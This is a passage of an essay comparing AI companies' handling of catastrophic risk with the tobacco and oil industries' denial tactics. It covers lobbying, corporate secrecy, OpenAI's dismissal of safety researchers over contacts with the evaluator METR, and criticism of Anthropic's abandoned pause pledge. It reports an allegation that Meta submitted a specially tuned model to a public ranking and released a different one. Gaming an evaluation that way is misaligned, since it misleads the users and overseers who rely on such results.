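An AI company may reasonably act on theory, surveys and a few alarming incidents when the possible harm is extinction, because greater potential harm justifies acting on weaker evidence. But it cannot also dismiss studies of users' mental health merely for being inconclusive, since the risk of extinction does not weaken the evidence for smaller harms.

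### Lobbying

Investors have come closest to the tobacco industry's public position. Partners at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz have called the case for catastrophic risk hypothetical or untestable. In August 2025 the firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the first to fund Leading the Future, a political group with more than $100 million to support candidates who favor lighter regulation of AI. Brockman gave his own money. Fifteen months later he signed the proposal for limits on superintelligence. These positions could be consistent if he wants one set of national or international limits instead of separate rules in each state, but voters who hear only from the group will not learn that one of its funders thinks AI needs limits.

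Anthropic's record is mixed. In 2024 it objected to parts of California's SB 1047 that would have let the state act against a developer before any harm had occurred. THE Journal's *Anthropic Offers Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) reports that the company found the original approach too inflexible for such a new technology, and that it gave the bill cautious support after legislators narrowed these powers. Governor Newsom later vetoed the bill.

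This is the closest Anthropic has come to the more-research defense. The company had a fair point that nobody yet knew which precautions worked, and bad rules might have required useless ones. But enforcement after the fact does little good against an irreversible catastrophe, the kind Anthropic warns about.

*What could be more topical on the EAF*, a page from an effective altruism forum, summarizes a critic's broader accusation that Anthropic systematically tried to weaken strong regulation in California, New York and the European Union, including whistleblower protections, while appearing to support oversight. However, Anthropic endorsed SB 53, California's 2025 law, including its whistleblower protections. In November 2026 Amodei went further and outlined a law with audits, embedded evaluators and limits on the speed of self-improvement. Anthropic has asked for more regulation as its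 estimate of the danger has grown, whereas cigarette makers kept asking for more research however much the evidence grew.

### What outsiders get to see

AI researchers used to share their work fairly freely. Hiscott writes that companies, which do a large share of AI safety research, have become much more secretive since 2020. Outsiders therefore have the same difficulty as readers of the Saranac Laboratory's asbestos reports, who could not know what the sponsors had removed. She also cites reporting that Meta may have submitted a specially tuned model to a public ranking and released a different one. That would be misleading advertising, but not concealment of a hazard.

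OpenAI at first handled the Hugging Face incident well. It disclosed the break-in and brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. METR published a detailed report in late August. According to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026), the *Wall Street Journal* reported on October 1 that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organization.

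ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives conflicting accounts of the dismissals. OpenAI says an investigation found the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Korbak says the company told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. In a joint letter, the researchers said Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes the company dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

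OpenAI has not said publicly what the three disclosed, so outsiders can't tell who is right. Companies have legitimate secrets, including some that would help thieves steal a model. The dismissals cannot have been an attempt to bury METR's findings, which were already public. But they could discourage other employees from speaking frankly to an evaluator, and the researchers say their former colleagues are now afraid. Employee-like access is much less useful to an outside evaluator if employees will not talk. An independent person who read the messages might resolve the dispute without publishing them.

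### No settled science to deny

When cigarette makers said in the 1970s that the link between smoking and lung cancer was "not proven", they contradicted a conclusion scientists had reached years before. Mobil's advertisements of the late 1990s contradicted the IPCC. A company that calls an AI catastrophe unlikely contradicts many experts, but it does not contradict a comparable body of results, because researchers have not established how likely a catastrophe is. LeCun's doubt in 2026 is therefore more like Fisher's doubt about smoking and cancer in the 1950s than the Tobacco Institute's in 1972.

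The harm from AI is also mostly in the future. Nobody can yet count its victims the way Doll and Hill counted lung cancer cases, so AI companies have no death toll to dispute. They can still conceal test results and incidents, which are the main evidence available now.

Companies selling cigarettes or gasoline had reason only to understate the danger of their products. AI companies may gain by understating the danger to avoid regulation, or by overstating it to impress investors or obtain rules that small competitors cannot afford to follow. Readers could safely discount a cigarette maker's reassurance, but with AI they have to ask what the company would gain from each statement.

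### Admitting the danger and continuing

A company that publicly warns of catastrophe cannot later claim that it did not know of the danger. It also cannot use uncertainty about the probability as a defense, because it has already said the danger is serious enough to justify slowing an industry. Addison Yeaman thought a warning on cigarette packets would protect his company against claims from smokers who had accepted the danger, but an AI company's warning does not offer the same protection, because most of the people a catastrophe would harm have not accepted the risk.

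The company therefore needs a different defense, and AI companies offer one openly. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever argued in *Governance of superintelligence* that stopping superintelligence would take something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might fail. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls a halt "both infeasible and undesirable" because Amodei believes that authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, that the benefits are great, and that people can build it safely. These arguments are about trade-offs, which cigarette makers avoided discussing by disputing whether smoking had been proven harmful.

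The claim that someone else would do it anyway is weak by itself. Smokers would have bought another brand if R.J. Reynolds had stopped making Camels, but that did not justify selling Camels. Amodei argues further that Anthropic makes the whole industry safer than it would otherwise be. He describes a "race to the top" in which one company adopts a careful practice, recruits choose that company because of it, and rivals copy the practice to compete. In 1953, by contrast, cigarette makers agreed not to compete on safety.

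Amodei also admits that a leading company speeds up the whole field, so Anthropic could raise or lower the danger overall. Nobody has measured how much its example reduces the danger or how much its competition adds to it. Amodei thinks the record supports him, but he runs a company worth more than a trillion dollars that would have to change completely if he were wrong. Karpf grants that Amodei's concern may be genuine but still objects to letting the industry regulate itself while Anthropic is winning the race.

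On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories say that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI "yet races to build it first", uses its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff, and has weakened its safety pledges. They conclude that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". More than 1,000 people signed within a week, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The signatories include all three researchers who argued in 2025 for rules that produce evidence, and people who want AI built as fast as possible. A few run or helped found other AI companies, so some signatories have interests of their own.

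The charge about pledges is well founded. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind (Constantin, 2026, *'Not a safe AI company'*). The center also says that Anthropic presents self-improvement to investors as a core advantage. If so, that is hard to reconcile with Amodei's view that companies should pursue it "very carefully, if at all". The statement is less fair in singling out Anthropic, since rivals are in the same race, according to its introduction. If critics direct their anger only at the company that talks most about the danger, other companies may learn to talk about it less.

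In a general defense of its record, Anthropic told Nolan that it had tried to show a company can build AI carefully and succeed commercially, and that it remained true to that vision. Amodei denies that his strategy means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He writes that if Anthropic ever came to believe that people could not build AI safely, "we would stop".

This promise has the same weakness as Robert Kehoe's about leaded gasoline, because it does not specify what evidence would make the company stop. The pledge Anthropic abandoned in February was more specific. The evaluators Anthropic has since given access could strengthen the promise, provided they can publish their findings and Anthropic says beforehand which findings would make it stop.
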